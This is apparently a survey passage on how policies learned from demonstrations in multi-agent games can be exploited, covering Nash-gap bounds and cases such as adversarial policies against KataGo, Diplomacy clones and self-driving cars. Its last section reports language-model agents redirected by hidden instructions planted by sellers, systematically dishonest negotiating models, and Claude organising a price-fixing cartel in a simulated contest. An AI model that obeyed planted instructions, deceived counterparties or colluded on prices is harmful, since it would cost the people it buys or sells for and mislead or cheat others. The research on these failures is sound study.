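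A weakness of the proof is that it measures a player's loss in the third state relative to that state's equilibrium value, whereas player 2 decides whether to enter by comparing entry with the 0 it gets by staying out. A learner that picks each action with probability 1/2 in the third state never averages less than 0 there, so player 2 gains nothing by entering, whichever version is true. Subtracting nearly all of the equilibrium value from the third state's payoffs repairs the construction. The expert still earns slightly more than 0 there, and player 2 gains whatever the learner gives up. The dependence on C_max, ε and H stays the same, though the constant 60 may change. For an infinite C_max, the experiment's payoffs with the safe action swapped are already enough to show the result.

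In the other direction, behaviour cloning reaches a Nash gap of order ε with a number of records of order

H⁴ |S| |A| C_max² / ε²,

up to logarithmic factors. The two bounds agree on ε, which is why Freihaut and colleagues call cloning rate-optimal for fixed data: no cleverer algorithm can improve on 1/ε², and none can avoid the dependence on C_max. An expert that answers questions during training removes that dependence.

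The upper bound grows with the square of C_max and the lower bound with C_max itself, so a ratio of 100 contributes a factor of 10,000 to the upper bound and 100 to the lower. The square may be an artifact of the proof, which multiplies the learner's average error by the worst ratio, as if all the errors were in the rarest state. The other factors in the upper bound are also large. For a game with 10 steps, 100 states, 4 actions, a ratio of 100 and ε = 1, the bound is about 40 billion records before constants. It is more useful for comparing games than for deciding how much data to collect.

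Freihaut and colleagues also tested cloning on a small race, in which two agents on a 3 × 3 grid start three steps from a goal and the first to arrive earns 1 from the other. The clone learned from demonstrations of either one equilibrium or a mixture of several, which visits more states. Its Nash gap was smaller with the mixture, but in both cases the gap stayed roughly constant as the number of records grew. This supports the theory better than the three-state experiment does, because the race was not designed to make cloning fail.

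### Fixed data that include rewards

A similar condition appears in offline learning, where the learner has a fixed dataset that also includes rewards. Freihaut and colleagues credit Cui and Du (2022), among others, with a lower bound showing that a small Nash gap in that setting requires *unilateral* coverage. The data must cover what happens when one agent departs from the equilibrium while the others keep to it, but they need not cover joint departures.

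A learner that sees the rewards still needs coverage, because a policy is an equilibrium only if no agent can gain by departing from it, and the learner cannot check this for a departure whose consequences it has never observed. With rewards, however, it can work out a good reply to the lorry's detour from records of several replies and their results, even if nobody in the records played well, whereas an imitator needs to see the expert's own reply. On the other hand, C_max includes only departures that are best responses to some policy, while unilateral coverage applies to departures in general.

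The lower bound for offline learning does not directly apply to imitation. According to Freihaut and colleagues, its construction does not fit the imitation setting, so they had to build their own games.

### When unseen states resemble recorded ones

The lower bounds assume that states are unrelated. Viano and colleagues study games whose states share known features. They describe each pair of a state s and a player's action a by a vector φ(s, a) of d numbers. They define a *linear Markov game* as one in which the player's expected reward and the probabilities of the next state are linear functions of this vector when the other players follow the expert.

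Their coefficient compares average features instead of states. Let φ̄ be the average feature vector at some step when one player uses a best response to some policy and the other follows the expert. Let Λ be the average of φφᵀ over the expert's data, plus a small multiple of the identity matrix so that it has an inverse. The feature-level coefficient C_φ is the largest value of

√( φ̄ᵀ Λ⁻¹ φ̄ )

over steps, players and best responses. It is large when a deviation produces a combination of features that the data rarely contain.

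If every state–action pair has its own feature, a pair that makes up 1 per cent of the data at some step, and that a deviation always produces, contributes √(1/0.01) = 10. Suppose instead that the features record only the type of situation and the action, and that the queue at the village bridge counts as the same type as queues at other one-lane bridges. If the matching pair of type and action makes up 20 per cent of the data, it contributes √(1/0.2), or about 2.2, even though the data contain no records from the village.

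For cloning, Viano and colleagues prove that on the order of H⁵ C_φ² d / ε² plays are enough, apart from logarithmic factors and a bound on the size of the game's parameters. The number of states no longer appears in the bound. When each pair has its own feature, squaring C_φ turns the 10 back into 100, so a rare pair affects this bound as it does the lower bound, without the extra square in the older cloning result.

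The features must not be too coarse. If φ is the same constant for every state and action, C_φ is 1, its lowest value, because the features don't distinguish any state or action from another. But such features can describe only a game in which the next state has the same distribution whatever the players do. The theorem also requires that policies built from the features can approximate the expert's. The features should therefore be just rich enough to describe the game and the expert. If the village bridge differs from the others in a way that the features leave out, C_φ will still look small, but the guarantee no longer applies.

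Viano and colleagues tried three sets of features in the grid race. The first gave each state–action pair its own feature, 288 in all, the second had 80 features based on how states relate to one another, and the third took 262 features from a linear neural network. Cloning fitted the demonstrations perfectly with the first two sets, but its Nash gap did not shrink. With the network's features, the gap fell to zero. The number of features did not determine the outcome, since cloning failed with both 80 and 288 features but succeeded with 262.

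Viano and colleagues infer from these results that C_φ is small for the network's features and large or infinite for the others, but they did not measure it independently. The experiment shows that generalisation can make cloning succeed in a small game, but not whether anyone could have picked the right features beforehand.

### Estimating the coefficient before deployment

C_max determines whether a company can safely clone its old app, so it would be useful to know it in advance. It can be calculated by hand in the three-state game, but Freihaut and colleagues say that this becomes difficult even in the grid race, which has 72 states, and call for efficient methods. Viano and colleagues likewise leave estimating C_φ to future work.

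The difficulty is partly computational, because the definition takes a maximum over infinitely many policies and all the best responses to each. The more basic obstacle is that an imitator lacks the information needed to find a best response, which includes the agents' rewards and, past the first unrecorded state, the expert's recommendations to the other agents.

The denominator is also hard to estimate. If a state is absent from 10,000 independent records, its true probability may be zero, but anything up to about 0.0003 is consistent with the data at the usual 95 per cent level. For a deviation that always reaches the state, the ratio could therefore be anywhere from about 3,300 to infinity. More records of the same kind would eventually help only if the ratio is finite.

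A company with a good simulator can still run a partial check without knowing the rewards. From each recorded state, the company simulates every possible action by one agent at a time, while the others follow the expert, and checks whether the next state is also in the records. If it always is, no single agent can leave the covered states, and C_max is finite. If some action leads outside, the result is inconclusive, because there may be no best response that uses that action. For the navigation app, the check would flag the lorry's turn into the village, along with every other turn that no driver took.

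## Games in which a small imitation error is enough

The structure of a game can limit what a deviator gains even where the data have gaps. In the ten-step example, if the village were slow even when empty, the lorry driver would earn at most 0.4 a step there whatever the tractor did. Turning off would then earn at most 0.5 + 9 × 0.4 = 4.1, compared with 5 for staying on the main road. The copy would still have no data on where to send the tractor after the lorry turned off, but the lorry driver could not gain by turning off, wherever the tractor went.

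### Dominant strategies

A policy is *dominant* for an agent if it is a best response to every policy the others might follow. In the changed example, staying on the main road is dominant for the lorry driver. The tractor driver earns the same on every road, so any policy is (weakly) dominant for them.

Bergerault and colleagues prove a bound for the case in which the expert's policy is dominant for each of n agents who act independently:

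NashGap(π) ≤ 2nε / (1−γ)².

Here ε is the largest cloning error of any agent. Agent i's cloning error is the average of Σ_a |πᵢ(a | s) − πᵢ^E(a | s)| over the states the expert visits, where πᵢ is the agent's learned policy and πᵢ^E is the expert's policy for that agent. If the expert is deterministic, ε is twice the frequency of wrong actions by the worst-copied agent.

The proof starts from the fact that the expert's own policy is a best response to the copy. The most that agent i can gain is therefore Jᵢ(πᵢ^E, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π). Adding and subtracting the expert's value Jᵢ(π^E) gives

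[ Jᵢ(πᵢ^E, π₋ᵢ) − Jᵢ(π^E) ] + [ Jᵢ(π^E) − Jᵢ(π) ].

In the first bracket, agent i follows the expert in both terms and only the other agents' policies change. In the second, every agent's policy changes. The performance difference lemma, a standard identity, expresses the difference in value between two joint policies as a sum of differences between their actions, taken over the states that one of the policies visits. Both brackets contain π^E, so Bergerault and colleagues can take the sum over the states the expert visits, which are the ones in the records.

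An agent's discounted return from any step is at most 1/(1−γ) in absolute value, and play lasts for effectively 1/(1−γ) steps. An average change of x in the action probabilities therefore changes an agent's value by at most x/(1−γ)². The other n−1 agents contribute at most (n−1)ε to the first bracket, and all n contribute at most nε to the second. The total is at most (2n−1)ε/(1−γ)², which the published bound rounds up.

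With n = 2, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the bound is 4 × 0.001 / 0.01 = 0.4, while the largest possible Nash gap is 2/(1−γ) = 20. With γ = 0.99, the same error gives a bound of 40 out of a possible 200. The bound becomes uninformative once ε reaches (1−γ)/n, so with a thousand drivers and γ = 0.9, the error must be below 0.0001 for the bound to be informative.

The bound needs no coverage condition, because dominance guarantees that one best response to the copy is the policy in the records.

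### When the best response moves only a little

Ana and Ben have no dominant strategy, because each prefers the tunnel only if the other takes the ring road. For such games, Bergerault and colleagues ask how far an agent's best response moves when the other agents' policies change slightly. They call a game *δ-continuous* at the expert's equilibrium if, whenever the others' joint policy differs from the expert's by at most ε on average, every best response of agent i differs from πᵢ^E by at most δ(ε). Both averages are over the expert's states, and δ lies between 0 and 2. The general bound is

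NashGap(π) ≤ (2nε + δ(ε)) / (1−γ)².

With more than two agents, the errors of the n−1 others add up, so δ should be evaluated at (n−1)ε. The published version omits this correction. The definition is also stricter than the proof requires, because it uses the best response that differs most from the expert's policy when any one best response would suffice. Under this definition, an indifferent tractor driver makes δ large even though nobody can gain by deviating.

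The bound is informative only if δ(ε) is below 2(1−γ). At γ = 0.9 that threshold is 0.2, so a deterministic best response must depart from a deterministic expert policy in fewer than a tenth of the (discounted) steps. The lorry driver's original detour does not meet this condition. It begins at the first step, which has weight 1−γ in the discounted state distribution, so δ is at least 2(1−γ) and the bound is at least 2/(1−γ), the trivial maximum. A deviation that begins at step t, counting from 0, adds 2γᵗ/(1−γ) to the bound, which is the largest loss still possible from that step on. Bergerault and colleagues are right that their bound, unlike one based on concentrability, can stay finite when a deviation leads to unrecorded states, but it is of little use unless one already knows that some feature of the game keeps the best response close to the expert's policy.

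Bergerault and colleagues use a chain game to show that visiting every state does not provide that knowledge. Player 1 can reach a final state directly or through a long chain of states. In the final state, player 2 chooses between two actions. The first gives player 2 a reward of 1 and player 1 a reward of −1, and the second gives player 1 a reward of 1 and player 2 nothing. In the expert's play, player 2 chooses the first action, so player 1 takes the long chain to delay the loss. This play visits every state, and an exact copy of it would be an equilibrium.

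Now suppose the copy makes a single mistake, choosing player 2's other action in the final state. Player 1 then wants to reach that state as soon as possible. For γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the chain-length formula gives 94 states. If play stays in the final state once it arrives, that state has a weight of about 0.000045 in the expert's discounted distribution. The mistake adds less than 0.0001 to the cloning error, but player 1 gains about 9 by going directly to the final state. This deviation makes the final state 20,000 times as frequent as in the records.

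In this chain, an imitation error below 0.000045 would be harmless, because it guarantees that the copy picks the wrong action in the final state less than half the time, and Player 1 then keeps to the long way. But for any given threshold, there is a longer chain in which an error below it can still do harm, so the only δ that holds for all fully covered games is the trivial one, δ(ε) = 2.

### Tests and entropy regularisation

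Bergerault and colleagues tested the general bound on a game of tag on a 2 × 3 grid with γ = 0.8. The tagger receives a constant penalty until it catches the other player, and then they swap roles. The researchers computed an equilibrium, added 400 different levels of noise to it to produce imitators of varying quality, and computed the best responses to each imitator. The Nash gap and δ tended to rise with the cloning error, and the bound held.

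This is a mild test. The factor 1/(1−γ)² is 25, and no Nash gap can exceed 10, so the bound is trivially true once δ passes 0.4. The noise was also similar in every state, whereas a real clone is reliable only in recorded states. The test therefore provides little evidence about deviations into unrecorded states.

The researchers also varied the strength of *entropy regularisation*, a bonus that each agent receives for randomising its actions. Without it, a best response can change abruptly. If one action is worth 0.1 more than another and a small change in the opponent's policy makes it worth 0.1 less, the agent switches from always choosing it to never choosing it. With the usual form of the bonus, the agent picks each action with a probability proportional to e^(value/τ), where τ is the temperature. The same change then moves the first action's probability from 73 to 27 per cent at τ =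 0.1, and from 52.5 to 47.5 per cent at τ = 1. In the game of tag, higher temperatures tended to lower δ. Bergerault and colleagues caution that this need not lower the Nash gap in a given game, because the bound is loose.

Another benefit of regularisation is that the expert gives every action some probability and so visits every state that the agents can reach, though perhaps very rarely. Whether these benefits hold in practice depends on the deviator. Bergerault and colleagues note that researchers often model human experts as regularised to allow for their irrationality, and a population of slightly erratic drivers may respond smoothly. But a haulier who has worked out the fastest route will take it every time, whatever temperature the company assumed in training.

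### What is hard to compute

Bergerault and colleagues prove that one way of calculating a copy's exploitability from the matching error alone is intractable, even if the company knows every reward and transition. The task is to compute the smallest Nash gap among all policies whose occupancy measure lies at a given distance from that of some Nash equilibrium. This is PPAD-hard, even for one-shot games with two players. PPAD is a class of search problems that always have a solution but for which nobody knows an efficient method, and finding a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game is one of the hardest problems in it.

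The proof shows that a fast way of computing the smallest gap would also make it possible to find approximate equilibria quickly. If the smallest gap rises when the payoffs of a single action are made very low, the equilibrium needs that action. Testing every action this way shows which ones the equilibrium uses, and solving a linear program then gives their probabilities.

The result concerns only the best case, while a company would usually want the worst case or the Nash gap of the copy it has trained. If the game is known, that copy's Nash gap is easy to compute, because it takes only one best response per agent. Upper bounds such as 2nε/(1−γ)² also remain available, and Bergerault and colleagues note that other analytical bounds may exist. As with any worst-case result, particular families of games may be much easier.

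### Very large populations

A *mean-field game* models a very large population as infinitely many identical agents. Each agent's reward r(s, a, μ) and transitions P(s′ | s, a, μ) depend on its own state and action and on μ, the distribution of the population over states. A single deviating agent cannot change μ. It can enter states missing from the demonstrations, but it cannot lead other agents into them, so it cannot gain from how the learned policy would make the others act there.

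Ramponi, He and colleagues (2023), in *On Imitation in Mean-field Games*, set out the theory of imitation for this case. They measure the Nash gap when the whole population uses the learned policy π. Let V(π′, π) be what one agent earns by following π′ in a population that follows π. The gain from deviating to π′ splits into the same deviation, expert and value terms as before:

[ V(π′, π) − V(π′, π^E) ] + [ V(π′, π^E) − V(π^E, π^E) ] + [ V(π^E, π^E) − V(π, π) ].

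The middle term is at most zero because the expert policy is an equilibrium. The deviation term now compares the same deviator in two populations. It is small if the populations are similar and rewards and transitions change gradually with μ. Let L_r and L_P be the largest rates at which rewards and transitions, respectively, change with μ.

If transitions do not depend on the population (L_P = 0), imitation is about as easy as with a single agent. For rewards of size at most r_max, the Nash gap is at most H²(r_max + 2L_r)ε for cloning and H(r_max + 2L_r)ε for adversarial imitation, which matches occupancy measures.

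Congestion makes transitions depend on the population, and mistakes can then feed on themselves. If the population of copies differs from the expert's by d_h at step h, the difference changes everyone's transitions by up to L_P · d_h, and the copies add new mistakes of size ε:

d_{h+1} ≤ (1 + L_P) d_h + ε.

The difference can therefore grow like (1 + L_P)ʰ. The bound for cloning becomes

( H² r_max + 2(1 + L_P)ᴴ (L_r + r_max)/L_P² ) ε.

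Earlier adversarial methods train a single learner inside a population that still behaves like the expert, and their bound is exponential too. Ramponi and colleagues propose to match the occupancy measure of a population made up entirely of learners, which gives

( (2L_r + r_max)H + 3L_P r_max H² ) ε.

With L_P = 0.1, L_r = 0, r_max = 1 and ε = 0.001, the bound for cloning is 26 for 50 steps and about 2,770 for 100 steps, which is far above the largest possible gap of 200. The population-matching bounds are 0.8 and 3.1. The comparison is a little unfair to cloning, because its ε measures only errors in the actions taken in the expert's states, while the ε for population matching measures errors in the population's distribution over states, which can grow exponentially. Ramponi and colleagues did not build a practical algorithm for population matching.

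An "attractor" game illustrates the theory. Everyone starts in a good state with reward 0, and there is a bad state with reward −1 that nobody can leave. One action leads straight to the bad state. The other leads there with a probability that rises with the share of the population already in it. The expert always chooses the second action and stays in the good state, but the learned policy chooses the first with probability α. If the second action's probability of leading to the bad state equals the share already there (L_P is then of order 1), and α = 0.01, nearly everyone is in the bad state after nine steps. Over 25 steps, each agent loses 18.6 on average.

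Ramponi and colleagues report this loss as the Nash gap, but it is the value gap. A deviator who never errs is still part of the same crowd, which pulls it into the bad state almost as quickly as the others. It loses 18.4, so deviating gains it only 0.2. However strong the attraction, the gain in this game is at most αH(H−1)/2, which is quadratic in the horizon.

The gain becomes large if the game also has an exit to a third state, where an agent loses 0.1 per step regardless of the crowd. Neither the expert nor the copy ever takes this exit. A deviator who leaves at once loses 2.4 instead of 18.6 and so gains 16.2. While few agents are in the bad state, their share roughly doubles at each step, so with 50 steps a slip rate of one in a million is enough for a gain of about 25. Ramponi and colleagues knew of no lower bound matching their exponential upper bounds, but this variant suggests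 that for cloning the exponential growth is not just an artifact of the proof.

*Population-Aware Imitation Learning in Mean-field Games with Common Noise* (Lambrecht and Laurière, 2026) extends the analysis to shocks that hit everyone at once, such as a storm over the whole city. The population then moves unpredictably, and a good policy has to react to it. If L_E is the rate at which the policies react, the exponential factor in the cloning bound becomes (1 + L_P + L_E)ᴴ. The error can therefore grow exponentially even if transitions don't depend on the population, because agents respond to shifts that their own mistakes have caused. The bound for adversarial imitation stays quadratic in H.

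They also show that a single copy made by cloning loses at most H² r_max ε in a population of experts, with no condition on how gradually anything changes. A trial with a few copies among many experts could therefore go well and still reveal little about what happens when everyone switches to the copy.

In three simulated environments, policies that observed the population were less exploitable than policies that did not. The experiments did not compare cloning with adversarial imitation, so they did not test the difference between the exponential and quadratic bounds. The theory covers only deviators whose policies change gradually with the population. It does not cover, for example, a driver who switches routes abruptly when traffic on a road reaches a certain level.

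### How often real settings qualify

Dominant strategies are uncommon where agents strongly affect one another, but some institutions create them on purpose. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, bidding what the item is worth to you is dominant, though this can fail when bidders have a budget to spread over several auctions. A company that recommends routes can check individual detours. If a detour on empty roads would take longer than the recommended route in the worst traffic, no driver who cares only about time will gain from it. This check would rule out many detours, but it requires knowing what drivers care about, and it can't rule out the shortcuts that tempt them.

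Continuity is harder to verify because δ depends on best responses, which an imitator usually can't compute. Bergerault and colleagues could compute them in the game of tag.

The mean-field condition looks the most promising for traffic, but a large number of agents is not always enough. *When is Mean-Field Reinforcement Learning Tractable and Relevant?* (Yardim, Goldman and He, 2024) studies finite populations that use the equilibrium of the game with infinitely many agents. If shifts in the population die out over time, the Nash gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of agents. If shifts can amplify, then in some games the gap grows linearly with the horizon H unless N is of order 2ᴴ, which is about a million agents for 20 steps and a trillion for 40.

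Road traffic may be far from this worst case. In *Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion*, Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues (2021) found that the mean-field approximation was generally very accurate on two small networks once there were more than a few dozen vehicles. They also applied it to a model of the Sioux Falls road network with over 14,000 vehicles and 100 time steps. However, they computed equilibria from known travel costs rather than learning policies from demonstrations.

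Their model also makes a vehicle's delay depend only on the proportion of vehicles on the same road. This is reasonable for a motorway, where one more car adds a fraction of a second to everyone's journey. At the village bridge, a single lorry can block the road for everyone behind it, however many cars there are in the rest of the city. A haulier with a thousand vans is not a negligible part of the population either, since rerouting the vans together can shift traffic across a whole district.

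## Cases in which learned policies were exploited

The results so far show when another agent could exploit a learned policy, but not how often this happens. A real case is an example of the problem if the other party acted for its own gain, its actions led the policy into situations outside the training data, and the policy was learned from demonstrations. Hardly any case clearly meets all three conditions. The closest well-measured case is a program that learned to play the board game Diplomacy from human games. Most of the other cases involve policies trained in a different way, so they are only indirect evidence about imitation.

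### Opponents trained against a fixed policy

Ordinary reinforcement learning can search for a best response to a fixed policy. The search may not find one, so its result is a lower bound on how exploitable the policy is. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) applied this method to contests between simulated robots. The target policies had trained for at least 680 million time steps by *self-play*, which means practising against older versions of their opponents. The new opponents trained for 20 million steps and could observe the target's actions but not the inside of its network.

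In one contest, a runner tries to cross a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker won 47 per cent of the games. A blocker trained to exploit the runner's policy won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

To check that the posture caused the falls, Gleave and colleagues replaced the runner's view of its opponent with a fixed, typical position. The blinded runner won 99 per cent of its games against the same opponent but lost 78 per cent against a normal blocker, more than it had lost before. The opponent's advantage therefore came from what the runner could see. When the runner could see this opponent, its network's activity was also very unlike its activity in normal games.

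The trained opponent succeeded because its training had found the particular unfamiliar states in which the runner did badly. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp were also unfamiliar, but they won less than 1 per cent of the games in this contest and in sumo wrestling, though up to half in a penalty shoot-out. But in sumo, where a player who falls loses, the trained opponents did worse than ordinary ones against two of the three humanoid targets.

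In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents to exploit KataGo, then the strongest public Go program. Training their best opponent took about 14 per cent as much computation as training KataGo. It won 97.3 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than the best humans. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, the opponent still won 72 per cent of 50 games.

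The same opponent loses to human amateurs, so superior play does not explain these results. The opponent draws KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then captures the ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning is typically above 99 per cent for most of the game, and often collapses only one move before the capture.

The evidence that such rings were missing from KataGo's training is indirect. When its developers started 0.08 per cent of the training games from positions of this kind, the opponent's win rate fell steeply, which suggests that ordinary self-play had seldom produced them. (Retrained opponents later beat the hardened versions too, and *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports a 56 per cent win rate against one of them.)

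KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited these weaknesses before they did. After they found the ring strategy, a Go expert on the team learned it from the game records and won over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. A weakness can therefore go unnoticed through years of heavy use, and the method of exploiting it can then spread quickly. If the navigation company saw no exploitation in the new app's first year, that would be poor evidence that no profitable detour exists.

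In both experiments, the opponent was rewarded during training for winning, so it acted for gain. Neither target learned from demonstrations. Self-play at least exposes a policy to opponents that are trying to beat it, whereas records of an equilibrium contain no profitable deviations. Policies that imitate such records might therefore be easier to exploit than policies trained by self-play, but these experiments did not compare the two.

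### A policy cloned from human games

In Diplomacy, seven players simultaneously move armies and fleets on a map of Europe. In *Human-Level Performance in No-Press Diplomacy via Equilibrium Search*, Gray, Lerer and colleagues (2020) trained a policy on 46,148 online games, copying only players with above-average ratings. If this policy plays all seven sides, each side gets a seventh of the total score on average, or 14.3 per cent.

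An exploiter trained to play one side against six copies of the clone scored at least 54 per cent, so the clone's Nash gap is at least about 40 percentage points out of a possible 86. Human experts found the clone harder to exploit. The top two finishers at the 2017 World Diplomacy Convention averaged 22.5 per cent over 35 games against it. They had scored 39.1 per cent against an older clone by another team, so better imitation did help.

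In this case, an opponent acting for gain beat a policy learned from demonstrations, but it is unclear whether the opponent won by reaching positions that human games don't contain. Other results in the paper suggest that it didn't need to. A simpler program looked only one turn ahead and chose among the moves that the clone rated most likely for a human playing that side. It scored 69.3 per cent against a more predictable setting of the clone. In positions from games between programs, the clone's choice for a single turn was also almost as exploitable as a random pick from 50 plausible moves.

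Much of the weakness may therefore lie in familiar positions, as it does for the learner that always recommends swerving in Chicken. It may even come from the experts, since human players can also be exploited. We can't calculate the regret gap without knowing how much a best response would gain against the experts.

Gray and colleagues also built SearchBot, which uses the clone to predict the rest of the game and computes an approximate equilibrium for the current turn. The human experts scored 5.7 per cent against it, well below an equal share. They played SearchBot last, so lack of experience can't explain the drop. SearchBot is not a pure imitator, because its search also uses the rules of the game and an estimate of each side's final score. In theory, a learner needs this kind of information in situations its demonstrations don't cover.

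SearchBot takes at least a minute per turn, too slow to train an exploiter against, so Gray and colleagues cloned it from games it had played against itself. A trained exploiter scored at least 42 per cent against the clone. This is a cleaner test of imitation because the expert was a program that two of the world's best players could not beat. It still does not measure the regret gap, since the clone faced a trained exploiter and SearchBot faced humans. Gray and colleagues consider SearchBot "almost certainly" less exploitable than its clone.

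### Measurements since then

Later studies have mostly tested policies from reinforcement learning. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) reports results for Liar's Poker, a bluffing game about hidden digits. Opponents trained against an early version of a self-play program gained about 1.0 units per round. They gained about 0.25 against more fully trained versions, so longer training reduced the weakness but did not remove it.

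*Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a two-player fighting game in which a trained exploiter won more than half its games against policies from every method tested, including methods designed to approach an equilibrium. People could also beat the policies fairly consistently with simple tactics, such as staying on the defensive and timing low kicks.

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the attacker is a third party in the video game StarCraft II and in driving simulations. It reduced the targets' success rate in all six settings, including from 100 to 4 per cent in one StarCraft map and from 72 to 28 per cent at a simulated junction. The attacker resembles the saboteur more than the lorry driver, because it aims to make the target fail. A road user who only wants to arrive sooner would have no reason to do this unless the target's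 failure cleared the road.

Viano and colleagues could not compute an exact best response to an imitation learner in a game with about 4 × 10¹² states, and a match against a perfect player would not show how exploitable the learner is. They therefore built an opponent that plays inferior moves at random while it is losing, to push the learner into states it has not visited, and switches to perfect play as soon as the learner makes a decisive mistake. A company that tests its clone only against strong, conventional opponents could miss the weaknesses this opponent is designed to find.

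### Drivers and pedestrians around self-driving cars

Drivers can gain time by cutting in front of a cautious self-driving car. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, looked for this in 25,906 short recordings of traffic around Waymo's self-driving cars. They compared 706 cut-ins in front of the Waymo car with 3,172 in front of nearby human-driven cars. The median gap was 7.58 metres in front of the Waymo car and 9.57 metres in front of the others.

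The difference is statistically clear but modest. In a random pair of cut-ins, one from each group, the Waymo gap is shorter about 57 per cent of the time. But gaps under 5 metres were rarer in front of the Waymo cars, at 9.1 per cent compared with 14.4 per cent in the other group.

Alhuraish and colleagues suggest that drivers may deliberately exploit a car they know will give way, or may correctly judge that it is safe to merge in front of a car that brakes reliably. The recordings can't distinguish between these explanations. Alhuraish and colleagues treat the merging cars' speed as a sign of exploitation, since these cars were a median of 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo car they merged in front of, compared with 3.8 km/h for other target cars. But a car that is pulling away needs less room, so the higher speed could also explain part of the shorter gap. The gap was still shorter for Waymo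 cars (7.51 against 9.25 metres) when they compared only cases in which the car behind was travelling at a similar speed, but this doesn't control for how much faster the merging car was.

The paper's distance figures are also inconsistent with its definitions. The median smallest distance during the whole manoeuvre is 12.10 metres, which is larger than the median gap at entry. As defined, the smallest distance can't exceed the gap at entry, so at least one of the two figures must measure something other than what the paper describes.

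Even if some drivers do exploit self-driving cars, the situation is probably not new to the cars, because other drivers cut in all the time. Designers want a self-driving car to slow down and restore its distance when this happens. Alhuraish and colleagues describe such cars' policies as rule-based, and their data don't show how much of Waymo's policy was learned from demonstrations. The case is closer to Chicken, where one driver drives straight on because the other is known to swerve, than to the queue at the village bridge.

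Pedestrians can exploit a vehicle that always stops by stepping out in front of it. Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a possible remedy with 27 people, who each crossed the path of a small real vehicle 20 times. The vehicle's controller solved a repeated version of Chicken and chose between full and half speed at random, with the equilibrium probabilities, so the vehicle did not always yield.

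Pedestrians got through first in 57 per cent of the situations where a conflict was possible. This is weak evidence about who had the advantage, because the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after each pedestrian win and further away after each loss, which pushes the result towards an even split. The experiment also did not include a vehicle that always yields for comparison, and the vehicle moved at only 0.2 metres per second for safety.

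During the experiment, a person on board could stop the vehicle in an emergency and did so three times. The pedestrians involved all said afterwards that they had been testing this person on purpose, knowing the person would stop the vehicle, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard.

Some evidence points against exploitation. *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions* (2026) found that pedestrians yielded more often to automated vehicles than to human-driven ones, perhaps because they were unsure how the vehicles would react. But the interactions came from a trained model of pedestrian behaviour, so they are weaker evidence than direct observation.

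### False traffic in navigation services

The public evidence on navigation services is older and anecdotal. In 2020 the artist Simon Weckert pulled a handcart full of phones along streets in Berlin, and Google Maps displayed a traffic jam. In the mid-2010s, newspapers reported that residents of some American suburbs had filed false accident reports in the app Waze to keep through traffic off their streets.

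The residents stood to gain, while Weckert was making a point. Both altered the service's inputs without changing the road itself, so neither case is a strategic deviation. The cases also don't show that gaps in demonstrations caused the services to respond badly. It would be much harder for people outside the company to recognise a deviation like the lorry driver's, which is a real detour that benefits the driver because of how the app reroutes everyone else.

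### Language models that trade and negotiate

A large language model first learns to predict human text, which is a form of imitation, and its developers then train it to be helpful and to complete tasks. A model that runs a shop or buys goods is therefore only partly a policy learned from demonstrations, and few of those demonstrations will have shown shopkeeping.

In the best-known trial, *Project Vend* (2025), Anthropic let a version of its AI model Claude run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. Claude's instructions, reproduced in Willison's *Project Vend*, were to generate profits. In the first phase, staff talked Claude into selling goods, notably tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss.

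In the second phase, Anthropic used newer models, added tools for tracking costs, and gave the shopkeeper a manager, which was another copy of the same model. Discounts fell by about 80 per cent and free items by half. But the manager tripled refunds, doubled store credits, and approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. The shop started to make money, which Anthropic credits more to fixed procedures for checking prices and delivery times than to the manager. Some staff still tried to buy gold bars below their market value, and one persuaded the shopkeeper that a colleague had been elected chief executive.

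Newspaper reporters who tested the system also got free goods. The OECD's *AI-Run Vending Machines Suffer Financial Losses and Manipulation in Real-World Trials* (2025) puts the losses at over $1,000, in a summary marked as AI-generated. The customers gained from what they did, but many were mainly having fun or looking for flaws on Anthropic's behalf. Anthropic suspects that training the model to be helpful made it behave like a friend instead of a trader. If so, customers exploited a habit that training had reinforced, and it is unclear how far they took the model outside its training data.

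In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) studied manipulation in a simulated market where language models buy for customers from other models that represent businesses. They gave some businesses false credentials, invented reviews, warnings about competitors, or hidden instructions to the buyer. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was almost unaffected, but with GPT-4o and two smaller open models, hidden instructions often redirected all payments to the manipulative business.

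All the models tended to accept the first offer they received, choosing it in 60 to 100 per cent of cases. Bansal and colleagues estimate that answering first was worth 10 to 30 times as much as answering later. A business could profit from this by replying quickly with a mediocre offer. No business in the experiment did this deliberately, because the businesses did not learn from results and the researchers had written the manipulations for them. The study therefore shows only that an opportunity for strategic deviation exists.

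Language models have so far been inconsistent at exploiting one another. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, told negotiating models what the other side wanted. The models used this information in their reasoning but did not reliably get better deals, and opening offers largely determined the outcome. *Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) found that models with private information about a product were systematically dishonest and the less informed side was mildly credulous, but the dishonest models did not gain from it in bargaining.

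That may change when developers train models to bargain. In the same study, training for higher profits produced stronger and less honest negotiators. Training buyer and seller together favoured the seller and left the two with less in total than untrained models had achieved. Futurism described a simulated contest between vending-machine operators in which Claude took advantage of others by organising a price-fixing cartel, sending competitors to expensive suppliers, and selling them stock at a considerable markup when they were desperate.

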